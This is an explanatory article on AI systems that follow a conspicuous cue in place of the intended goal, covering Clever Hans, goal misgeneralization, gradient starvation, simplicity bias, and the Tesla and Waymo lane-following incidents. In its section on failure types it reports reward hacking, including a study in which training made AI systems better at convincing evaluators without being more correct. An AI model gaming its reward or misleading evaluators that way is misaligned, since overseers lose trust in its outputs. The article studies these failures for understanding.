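# AI systems that follow a conspicuous cue instead of the goal it marks

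## What does it mean to follow a cue instead of the goal?

Engineers make most present-day AI systems by training them on a large set of examples, scoring what they do, and adjusting them to raise the score. In those examples, what the engineers care about often occurs together with another feature that is easier to learn. For example, the coin in a video game may always lie at the right-hand end of the level, or the better answers may tend to be longer. A system can earn a high score by learning the other feature, and the error stays hidden until the system meets a case where the two don't occur together. Psychologists found the same problem in a horse before computers existed.

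Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a Berlin mathematics teacher who spent years giving him lessons. By 1904 Hans appeared to add, read, spell and name musical tones, tapping out his answers with a hoof, and a commission of experts had found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained the horse's performance in *Clever Hans* (1911). Hans's questioners had always known the right answer, so Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't.

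Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals on them, held so that the questioner could see the number in some trials and nobody could in others. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody knew it, he was correct in 8% of 49. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the test knowing the answer. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or a bad mood could not explain the difference.

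Next he fitted Hans with large blinders. When Hans couldn't see the questioner, he got 6% of 35 answers right. When the questioner stepped into view, with the blinders still on, Hans got 89% of 56 right, so discomfort didn't cause the failures. Hans was watching the questioner's head. People bent forward slightly to look at his hoof, and he began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up a little without knowing it, and he stopped.

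In the last and decisive trials, Pfungst asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and held still until 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests came out the same way.

Von Osten had rewarded correct answers with bread and carrots, and by Pfungst's reconstruction that was enough to teach the horse to respond to his movements. The wooden pins, counting balls and spoken words changed from lesson to lesson, while his body moved at the end of every correct count. Von Osten meant to teach counting, but he rewarded the horse for stopping at the right moment, which it could do by watching him.

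In machine learning terms, counting was the *intended goal*, which is what the teacher wanted Hans to do. The movement of the questioner's head was the *cue*, a feature that accompanies the intended goal in training but is not the goal itself. A *conflict test* consists of trials in which the cue and the goal call for different responses. Putting blinders on Hans only removes the cue, so a failure shows that he needed it. Asking him for 13 while signaling 20 shows whether he followed the goal or the cue.

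A test must actually separate the cue from the goal. Von Osten's first blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether the horse, Hans, had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have found that Hans was right about half the time without sight and concluded that he did not need to see anyone.

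### Training, reward and policy

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many numbers that training adjusts. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, is scored on how often it gives the right label. An agent, which acts over a series of steps, receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it has done, and training strengthens whatever behavior brought more reward. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose actions.

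Because no formula can compute whether a chatbot's answer is good, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a second model to predict those preferences. This *reward model* then scores answers during the chatbot's training.

Inputs unlike those a system met in training are *out of distribution*. On these inputs, a link between a feature and the right answer that held throughout the training data can fail. Researchers call such a link a *spurious correlation*. *Shortcut learning* means learning a rule that relies on such a link and still passes the usual tests. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues used the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) to group many scattered failures. One of their examples is a pneumonia detector that responded to a metal token showing which hospital had taken the X-ray. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin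 as its example of a wrong lesson drawn from training data. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) cites work that found a close link between answer length and training on human preferences.

| Intended goal | Cue | Situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | The right-hand end of the level, where the coin always lay in training | A level with the coin somewhere else |
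| Keep the car in its proper lane | Painted lines | Old paint that no longer matches the road |
| Detect pneumonia on an X-ray | A mark that identifies the hospital | Scans from a hospital the model has not met |
| Give a good answer | A long answer | A short correct answer beside a long poor one |

Whether a system learns to follow the goal or the cue depends largely on how often the cases in the right-hand column occur in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define such cases formally for agents. They use one reward function for the intended goal and another for the cue, each assigning a number to every step the agent can take. A game level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best by the cue's reward function is also best by the intended one, so training on that level gives no signal against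 an agent that follows the cue perfectly. A level is "distinguishing" if some policy that is best by the cue's reward function falls short on the intended one by more than a set amount.

### Four failures that look alike

A system that does the wrong thing in a new situation may have failed in any of several ways, and the remedies differ.

An AI system that fails under new conditions may simply have broken down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order while a partner bot that knew the order went ahead of it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This is a *capability failure*, in which an agent becomes incompetent under new conditions and shows no sign of pursuing another goal. When the researchers instead replaced the partner with a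 bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skillfully around every obstacle and followed the bot, collecting repeated penalties and doing far worse than an agent moving at random.

An agent that breaks down needs a different fix from one that plans toward the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving an agent's ability to predict the consequences of its actions should reduce breakdowns, but will help an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

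Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, and the system correctly learns to do something its designers did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*.

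In the coin example, by contrast, the reward contained no mistake. As Bengio and colleagues (2025) stress in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the agent received its reward if and only if it collected the coin. But "collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level" both fitted everything the agent had experienced, so the reward left the goal ambiguous.

Finally, the system may not have learned to follow the cue at all. Suppose an engineer writes code that tells a car to steer midway between two painted lines, and old paint leads toward a barrier. To an observer, this looks the same as a learned mistake, but the car is following its code, and a reviewer could have found the fault by reading it. A car may also combine a learned line detector with a hand-written rule for following the lines, and then someone has to establish which part went wrong before classifying the error.

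The ambiguous case is called *goal misgeneralization* when the training feedback was correct but the system competently pursues a goal other than the intended one in new conditions. Shah and colleagues define this by behavior alone, so the system need not represent a goal internally or want anything. They also require that the system be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, or be quickly tunable to do so.

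Clever Hans falls outside the definition under that condition because he could not count. The pneumonia detector probably does too, since according to Geirhos and colleagues it had learned little about pneumonia. Shortcut learning is the better term for both. The coin agent fits the definition well, because an agent that can cross the whole level can usually reach a coin in the middle of it. An earlier definition, which requires only goal-directed behavior that earns little reward, would arguably include Clever Hans.

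Richard Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, proposes telling a wrong reward from an ambiguous one by using the original reward function to score the unwanted but competent behavior in the new situation. The reward was wrong if the behavior still scores high, and the goal misgeneralized if it scores low. The agent trailing the misleading bot collected penalties, so its behavior is goal misgeneralization, as in the coin example. But the method only works if the reward function gives a definite score in the new situation. Ngo concedes that when the new situation is very different from training, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it, even for human evaluators, which blurs the distinction.

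The distinction between a wrong reward and misgeneralization is even harder to draw when the reward is itself a learned model. Suppose human raters always prefer the better of two answers, and the better answer is usually longer. The reward model learns to score length, and the chatbot trained on those scores learns to write long answers. The chatbot correctly learned a wrong reward, since its scores favored length. It is also true that the misgeneralization happened one step earlier, in the reward model, because the raters' feedback was correct but left the goal ambiguous.

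*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) lists errors in learning the reward model and errors in learning the policy as separate hazards. A reward model can go wrong even on correctly labeled data, because many different scoring rules fit the same human judgments, and a policy can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of training has no true reward function, only a stand-in that the developers fitted to preferences.

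InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, is hard to classify. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that it had met few harmful questions in training, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. That would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with each other. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, which seems right. The repair depends on what feedback the system received. Bad feedback needs correcting, good but ambiguous feedback needs added cases that separate the cue from the goal, and some systems will need both repairs.

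### Why ordinary test scores miss the error

Developers test their models on unseen examples, usually by shuffling the available data and setting part of it aside. This can detect a model that has only memorized its training examples, but not one that follows a cue, because shuffling spreads the cue evenly over both parts.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or use the position. All three work well on test pictures made the same way. But when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network's accuracy dropped to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

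A cue can raise a classifier's test score. For *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added coughs to only the "happy" clips in a set of emotional speech recordings, then trained a classifier on four recording sessions and tested it on a fifth. Its score for recognizing happiness, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.761 with the original recordings to 0.943 with the coughs. A developer choosing between the two classifiers by test score would have picked the one that relied on the coughs. Cues can also be present without anyone planting them. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study in which a classifier identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments of recordings alone, where nothing the patients said could have contributed.

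This can happen even when a few training levels separate the cue from the goal. Suppose one level in a thousand puts the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end, and scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that always goes right loses nothing on the 999 ordinary levels and at most 1 point on the other, so its average is at most 0.001 below the best possible. The gap will be just as negligible on a test set drawn from the same levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general: if the share of training levels that distinguish the cue from the goal is no larger than the shortfall from the best possible score that training allows, a policy that perfectly pursues the cue can count as successfully trained. The same policy does badly if most of the levels it meets after training distinguish the two. The theorem establishes that training can produce such a policy, but it doesn't establish how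 often, which depends on what the learner tends to pick up.

A conflict test would expose the agent immediately, but someone must first suspect the right cue. Before Pfungst, observers of Hans had proposed the questioner's tone of voice, his smell, his body heat and the movement of his hand toward the carrots in his pocket. One professional trainer searched for a signal for a long time and gave up. Von Osten was sure that the horse heard his unspoken thoughts, and he ran 48 trials with ear-muffs and placards that seemed to support this. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had appeared to be telling fine shades of color apart, which puzzled researchers because rats have poor color vision.

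## Why does training settle on the conspicuous cue?

Training cases in which the cue and the intended goal agree fit both equally well, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*. The learner's own tendencies then determine which one it follows. In the stars and moons task of Geirhos and colleagues, for example, the network that learned position was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors everywhere in an image, could not have learned that shortcut from the same pictures. More pictures of the same kind would not have helped the fully connected network, because every new star would still have appeared in one of the usual corners.

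A feature's *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data. Its *salience* is how readily a given learner picks it up, apart from predictivity. A short calculation shows that when two features are equally predictive, salience determines which one the learner relies on.

### A calculation with two features

Logistic regression, one of the simplest learning algorithms, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results into a score, and outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Let the correct label y be +1 or −1. The goal feature equals y and the cue equals 3y, so both always have the correct sign, but the cue is three times as large. With weights w₁ for the goal feature and w₂ for the cue, the score is y(w₁ + 3w₂).

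Training lowers a number called the *loss*, here ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = w₁ + 3w₂ is the score in the direction of the correct answer. The loss depends only on m, so the weights (10, 0), which ignore the cue, have the same loss as the weights (1, 3), which rely mostly on it. Both give m = 10 on every training case.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how fast the loss falls as that weight changes. Let q = 1/(1 + e^m), the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. The loss falls at rate q as w₁ grows and at rate 3q as w₂ grows, so every step moves w₂, the cue's weight, three times as far as w₁. If both weights start at zero, q is ½, and the first step, with a step size of 0.1, gives weights of 0.05 and 0.15. They stay in the ratio 1 to 3 throughout training.

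The goal feature then contributes w₁ to the score, and the cue contributes 3 × 3w₁ = 9w₁, or nine tenths of the total. Suppose the correct label is +1 but the cue is −3. The score is w₁ − 9w₁ = −8w₁, so the model follows the cue and answers wrongly. Further training on the same data only makes the model more confident in that wrong answer.

A larger cue contributes more to the score because its weight grows faster in training and because that weight is multiplied by the cue's size. A cue B times as large as the goal feature therefore contributes B²/(1 + B²) of the score, which is 90% when B is 3. Recording that cue in units three times as large would cut its share to 50% without changing the information in the data.

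### What a few conflicting cases change

Suppose that the cue points the wrong way in one out of a hundred training cases. The two rules now have different losses, since only the goal feature is always right. The table shows how training proceeds with steps of size 0.1. Both scores are for cases whose correct label is +1, so a positive score means a right answer.

| Steps | Goal weight | Cue weight | Score, ordinary case | Score, conflicting case |
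|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.2 | −3.0 |
| About 1,500 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0 |
| About 50 billion | 20.7 | 0.77 | 23.0 | 18.4 |

After 100 steps, the model gets 99% of the training cases right, and its average loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.05. But it fails every case in which the cue and the goal conflict. It gets these cases right only after about 1,500 steps, and even then the cue accounts for half the score on ordinary cases. Reducing the cue's share to a tenth takes about 50 billion steps.

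Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when some set of weights gets every training case right, logistic regression trained without a penalty on large weights converges in direction to the *maximum-margin* solution. This solution has the smallest weights, measured by w₁² + w₂², that give every case a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Ordinary cases require w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and conflicting cases require w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Together these require w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. In the limit, the cue gets no weight, however few conflicting cases there are.

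The approach is slow because each case changes the weights in proportion to q, which shrinks exponentially as the score grows. The cue's weight also stops falling. Ninety-nine ordinary cases raise it for each conflicting case that lowers it, and these effects balance once the cue contributes about 2.3 to the score (half the logarithm of 99). After that, the cue loses influence only because the goal's weight keeps growing as the logarithm of the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls as 1/t after t steps, while the error in direction generally shrinks only as 1/log t. Nacson and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, improved the rate to log t/√t by enlarging the steps as the gradient shrinks, which supports this explanation of the delay.

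Developers have good reason to stop training long before it reaches the limit. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% at pass 50 to 8.9% at the end. But the loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the model became more confident in its remaining mistakes. A developer monitoring that loss would have stopped early. In the two-feature calculation, a model stopped early still relies mainly on the cue. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect because it keeps the goal's weight from outgrowing the cue's. The solution also depends on the training method. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, did not reach the maximum-margin solution in Soudry and colleagues' tests.

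Training longer may not be enough with real data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyzed the same arrangement of ordinary and conflicting cases and found the same slow decay, which was slower when the correlation was stronger. They then showed that even the maximum-margin solution can use the cue. In the calculation above, every case is equally easy to classify by the goal feature. Real images vary, and a classifier needs larger weights to fit many images than to fit a few, probably because a bigger collection contains more odd ones. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the cue for the large ordinary group and fits only the small conflicting group by the goal feature. They also added a two-valued cue to a handwritten-digit task and reversed it at test time. The maximum-margin classifier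 did worse when the correlation had been stronger in training.

They also ran an experiment to separate the two mechanisms. Starting from a dataset with no correlation between cue and label, they copied the ordinary images until these outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Copies don't change the maximum-margin solution, so any added reliance on the cue had to come from the course of training. Neural networks trained on this data relied on the cue more. Researchers have tried the opposite with game-playing agents, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels of CoinRun, the game in the coin example.

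### How one feature holds back another

As q shrinks, each case changes the weights less. q starts at ½ and falls to about 0.007 by the time the score reaches 5, which makes each case's effect roughly 75 times smaller. If the cue produced most of that score, the goal feature has little chance left to be learned. This is called *gradient starvation*, a term Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, originally for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones.

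In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined this effect generally, saying that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. The two-feature calculation fits this definition. At a total score of 10, the goal feature contributes 5 if the cue is the same size, 1 if the cue is three times as large, and about 0.1 if it is ten times as large. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the training cases link them slightly. The proof covers networks wide enough to behave almost like linear models, trained with a small penalty on their weights.

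In one thought experiment, a network learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. The network can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, it makes no errors from which it could learn chess. On this view, the harm comes both from relying on the arrows and from failing to learn chess.

To test this, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large output scores, so that the cue alone could no longer reduce the loss to almost zero. One task was to tell blond celebrities from dark-haired ones in photographs. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% on its worst group, the blond men. With the new penalty, worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2% and overall accuracy fell to 91.6%.

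In the other task, networks sorted handwritten digits into low and high. Each digit's color usually matched its label in training and usually contradicted it in testing. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% with the first network to 68.4% with the second. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the color, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the color, but the second had also learned the shapes.

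The digit result is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. The researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them, while color predicted 80% to 90% in training. Even a learner with no bias toward salient features would have relied on color. The researchers also tuned the penalty using the test data. The photograph result is stronger evidence, although that version of the penalty had four settings to tune.

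Starvation is harmless, and can even help, when the strong feature is reliable, because it keeps the network from fitting weak accidental patterns.

### What makes a feature salient

In the calculation, salience was just size, but neural networks learn some features more readily than others for several reasons. One is that some rules are simpler to represent. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which color, scale, shape and orientation each gave the right label every time, then tested them on pictures in which these cues disagreed. Three quite different kinds of network all followed color, two of them almost exclusively. The results were much the same across ten random starting points, and when color was no longer informative, the networks followed scale instead.

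To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue by itself. Color needed about 1,200 adjustable numbers, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than the 273,000 in the largest network they tried. They argue that many more settings of a large network implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training from a random start is more likely to end at a simple one. When they disturbed networks that used shape, scale or orientation and trained them again, the networks drifted toward color, while networks that used color returned to it. Resistance to disturbance didn't fully match the order, since solutions based on shape withstood it better than those based on scale, although more networks had settled on scale.

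In the same test on photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender, and on gender more than on age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on the training combinations, so the photographs probably contained another cue that nobody had labeled.

Training's tendency to find simple rules is called *simplicity bias*, and researchers usually credit it with helping large networks work well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues showed how extreme this bias can be. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. A simple feature separates the classes at a single point, while the classes alternate several times along the range of a complex one.

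Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones, each perfectly predictive. The networks still performed perfectly when the researchers scrambled every complex feature at once, but fell to chance when they scrambled the simple one. The networks had the capacity to learn the complex features, and did so when the researchers removed the simple one.

In a second experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, although they could have scored 100% with any complex feature. This goes beyond underdetermination, because the data favored the complex features. Training several networks and combining their answers did not fix the problem.

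Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work used constructed datasets because there was no general definition of a "feature", and they define one for networks with a single hidden layer. The problem can also occur when the goal is simple. In the digit task of Nagarajan and colleagues, the classifier used the cue even though the cue was right only some of the time, while the goal was always right and needed only a linear boundary.

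In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how salient it is (which they call availability). They generated data from two noisy features, a goal feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a cue that did so at most as often. They made the cue more salient by multiplying it, by up to 64 times in some tests, or by hiding the goal feature behind extra transformations. They then compared each network's reliance on the cue with that of the statistically best classifier, which should use the cue a little. The networks relied on the more salient feature when both were equally predictive, and if the cue was salient enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks did so more.

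The result also held for pictures. A standard image network relied on the color of a larger object over the color of a smaller one, even when the larger object's color was the less reliable cue. This may explain why classifiers so often use backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph. When Hermann and colleagues made the background smaller or removed its color, a bird classifier became more accurate on birds in unusual settings.

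They found that purely linear models had almost no such bias, which seems to contradict the calculation above. Noise probably explains the difference. When each feature is sometimes wrong, the loss has a single lowest point, and a linear model trained to that point uses each feature according to its predictivity. Multiplying a feature by 64 just divides its best weight by 64. When both features are perfect, there is no lowest point, and the relative weights depend on the path training takes from the starting weights. A feature's size can therefore bias even a linear model if the data don't determine the relative weights or training stops early.

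For networks with one layer of nonlinear units, their theory gives a rule for weighing a feature's size against its predictivity. The network responds more to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's size and μ is its signal-to-noise ratio, which rises with predictivity. By this rule, when a goal feature is right 90% of the time, a cue three times as large will dominate if it is right more than about 67% of the time. The derivation assumes a very wide network and uses several approximations, so the rule predicts the direction of the bias better than its amount.

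Later work makes it harder to separate how predictive a cue is from how salient it is. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links cues to the patterns that a wide network learns fastest, and reports that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation with the correct label. Availability measured on a trained network is therefore not a fixed property of the cue. The measure can also miss cues. In a set of bird photographs, land birds were so common that guessing "land bird" became a shortcut, and the measure failed to detect a second cue that the network learned more slowly.

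### Spurious for what purpose?

Which feature counts as "the goal" and which as "the cue" depends on what the designers want, not on the mathematics. If they had wanted the larger feature, the same training run would count as a success. Bell and Wang (2026) make a related objection to the term "spurious correlation" in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. In statistics, the term means a correlation without causation, but very few of the machine-learning papers they surveyed use that definition. Researchers instead call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a person would use, or causes social harm.

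These standards can conflict. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, but neither causes the other, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. It is still stable, and a model could use one to predict the other. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine, developers may want a system to outperform people, in which case differing from human judgment is not a fault.

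Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the purpose, so definitions usually make the purpose explicit. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to the stated task. The water behind a duck is a spurious feature if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, but it is relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case the duck's feet are spurious. A correlation of any strength can be spurious, even a perfect one.

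This reply seems sufficient for the question of why training settles on a cue. People choose the goal, but whether a model then follows it or something else is a matter of fact that a conflict test can settle. The reply does require designers to say which features are relevant. That is easy for ducks but much harder for a chatbot's answers, since extra length sometimes makes an answer better.

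## What happened when vehicles and robots followed the cue?

Painted lines usually mark the edges of a lane, so a car that keeps between them usually stays in its lane. On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, ended up between two lines that didn't mark a lane. It hit a barrier, and its driver died.

### The Mountain View crash

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old engineer at Apple, was driving to work using Autopilot, a Tesla driver-assistance package that controlled speed and steering but required the driver to stay attentive. He was in the second lane from the left. Ahead, the leftmost lane became an exit ramp, and a paved wedge called a gore area separated the ramp from the through lanes. According to *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the National Transportation Safety Board's summary of its investigation,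 the car moved left into the gore area and struck a crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier.

Investigators reconstructed the last ten seconds from the car's log. Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, reported the sequence.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | Followed another vehicle at about 83 feet, with cruise control set to 75 mph |
| 5.9 | Steered left toward the gore, about 560 feet from the cushion |
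| About 5 | Lost the lines of its lane and began following lines that led left |
| 3.9 | Stopped detecting a vehicle ahead and accelerated from 61.9 mph |
| 3.5 | Detected a clear line on its right, while nearly centered between the two lines of the gore |
| 0 | Hit the cushion at 70.8 mph |

The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically. Huang neither braked nor steered.

In the last three and a half seconds, the car seems to have been following the cue. It centered itself between two clearly visible lines and sped up, which would have been correct in a real lane. The start of the turn is harder to explain. If the timings are right, losing the lines of its own lane cannot have caused the turn, because the car began steering left almost a second before it lost them.

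The board's staff could not pinpoint why the car steered left. They thought the likely cause was a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunshine on the cameras and the vehicle ahead. Video might have settled the question, but an investigator told a board meeting that the crash had damaged the car's computer too badly to provide it, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper. The paint was clearly worn, and Tesla's lawyers called the line "nearly obliterated." How much the wear contributed is uncertain.

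The car had steered toward the same place before. Huang's family told investigators that this happened so often that he had mentioned it to his wife and brother. *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020) reports that the board searched 15 days of logs and found one similar event, on February 27, when Autopilot turned the steering wheel 6 degrees toward the gore and corrected itself two seconds later. According to The Washington Post's *In 2018 crash, Tesla's Autopilot just followed the lane lines* (2024), lawyers for the family later used Tesla's data to count eleven swerves in a similar location over several months, including seven that the car corrected itself and four that required Huang to intervene.

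The two counts cover different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. Either one makes a random glitch less likely and suggests that something about the place was responsible. This could have been the paint, but it could also have been the shape of the road. The morning sun is another possibility, because both events the board described happened at around half past nine.

The board concluded that the crash probably happened because Autopilot steered into the gore "due to system limitations" and Huang did not respond. He was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too heavily on Autopilot. The board also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of whether drivers were paying attention. Another crash had wrecked the cushion 11 days earlier, and the state had not repaired it. Investigators thought Huang would probably have survived if it had been working.

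### Did the car learn to follow paint?

The phrase "system limitations" could mean that the detector missed worn lines, that a rule made the car follow the wrong ones, or both. Tesla engineer Akshay Phatak testified more specifically in a July 2023 deposition for the family's lawsuit. According to The Washington Post, he said Tesla had designed the system to follow painted lane lines wherever it detected them, and that it did not use maps to check whether a road was suitable.

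On this evidence, Tesla's engineers chose the cue, so the crash is a poor example of goal misgeneralization. Training may still have played a part. The car correctly detected the lines of the gore but treated them as the edges of a lane. The public evidence doesn't show whether that mistake came from a hand-written rule or from a network that had rarely seen a gore in training.

Tesla also relied on painted lines to decide where Autopilot should operate, a choice made by people rather than a learning algorithm. Since 2017, the board had urged the company to limit Autopilot to highways without cross traffic. Phatak argued that Tesla was already restricting it, because it worked only on roads with lane lines. When asked about a 2019 crash in Florida, in which Jeremy Banner's Tesla slid under a semi-truck, Phatak replied that the road had painted lines. But many roads with painted lines have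 cross traffic, and the Post had previously identified at least eight fatal or serious crashes on such roads with Autopilot on.

After the Mountain View crash, Tesla updated the software to recognize faded markings better and to alert inattentive drivers sooner. It also added a feature that sounds a chime and brakes hard when the car nears the end of the space it can drive in. Better line detection makes the cue more reliable, but would not help a car following clear lines in the wrong place. The new feature can help there because it checks whether the road ahead is clear. About two years after the crash, federal investigators could not determine whether the updated software would detect worn lines consistently enough to have prevented it.

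### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, told the Post in 2024 that it had designed its system knowing that lane markings can change, move or disappear. Road construction causes all of these, and in 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems. Its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 entries into work zones. In Phoenix, cars drove past signs for closed ramps once on April 11 and five times on April 19. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure on May 18. According to Waymo, the cars failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

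Waymo's filing does not show that its cars followed a cue. A car that fails to recognize a closure has a perception problem, which is a capability failure unless someone can show that the car relied on a misleading feature. A car that gives too much weight to other hazards is putting one part of the intended goal ahead of another. To show that the cars followed a cue, Waymo would have to identify a feature that usually accompanies an open lane and demonstrate that the cars followed it into closed ones. Nothing in the filing supports the guess that a car-sized gap between cones was such a feature.

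A passenger in one of the Bay Area cars told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. That sounds more like confusion than confident pursuit of the wrong goal, but one passenger's impression is weak evidence.

Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25. The amended filing that NHTSA received in July describes changes that addressed both reasons. The updated cars recognized construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed down when they might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff help more if a car entered one.

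The problem came back within months. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department did so because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused its freeway service in other states.

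Waymo then issued a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company listed eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. By the end of November, Waymo had no lasting fix and was keeping the cars off freeways. The June update was evidently not enough, but that doesn't show what kind of error remained. A perception problem, a badly set priority or a learned shortcut could each remain after a patch that had worked on the closures Waymo tested.

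### Copying the previous action

Researchers can train a driving policy, add or remove a suspected cue, and observe what changes. Much of this work uses *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert saw. In its simplest form, *behavioral cloning*, each recorded moment is a separate training example.

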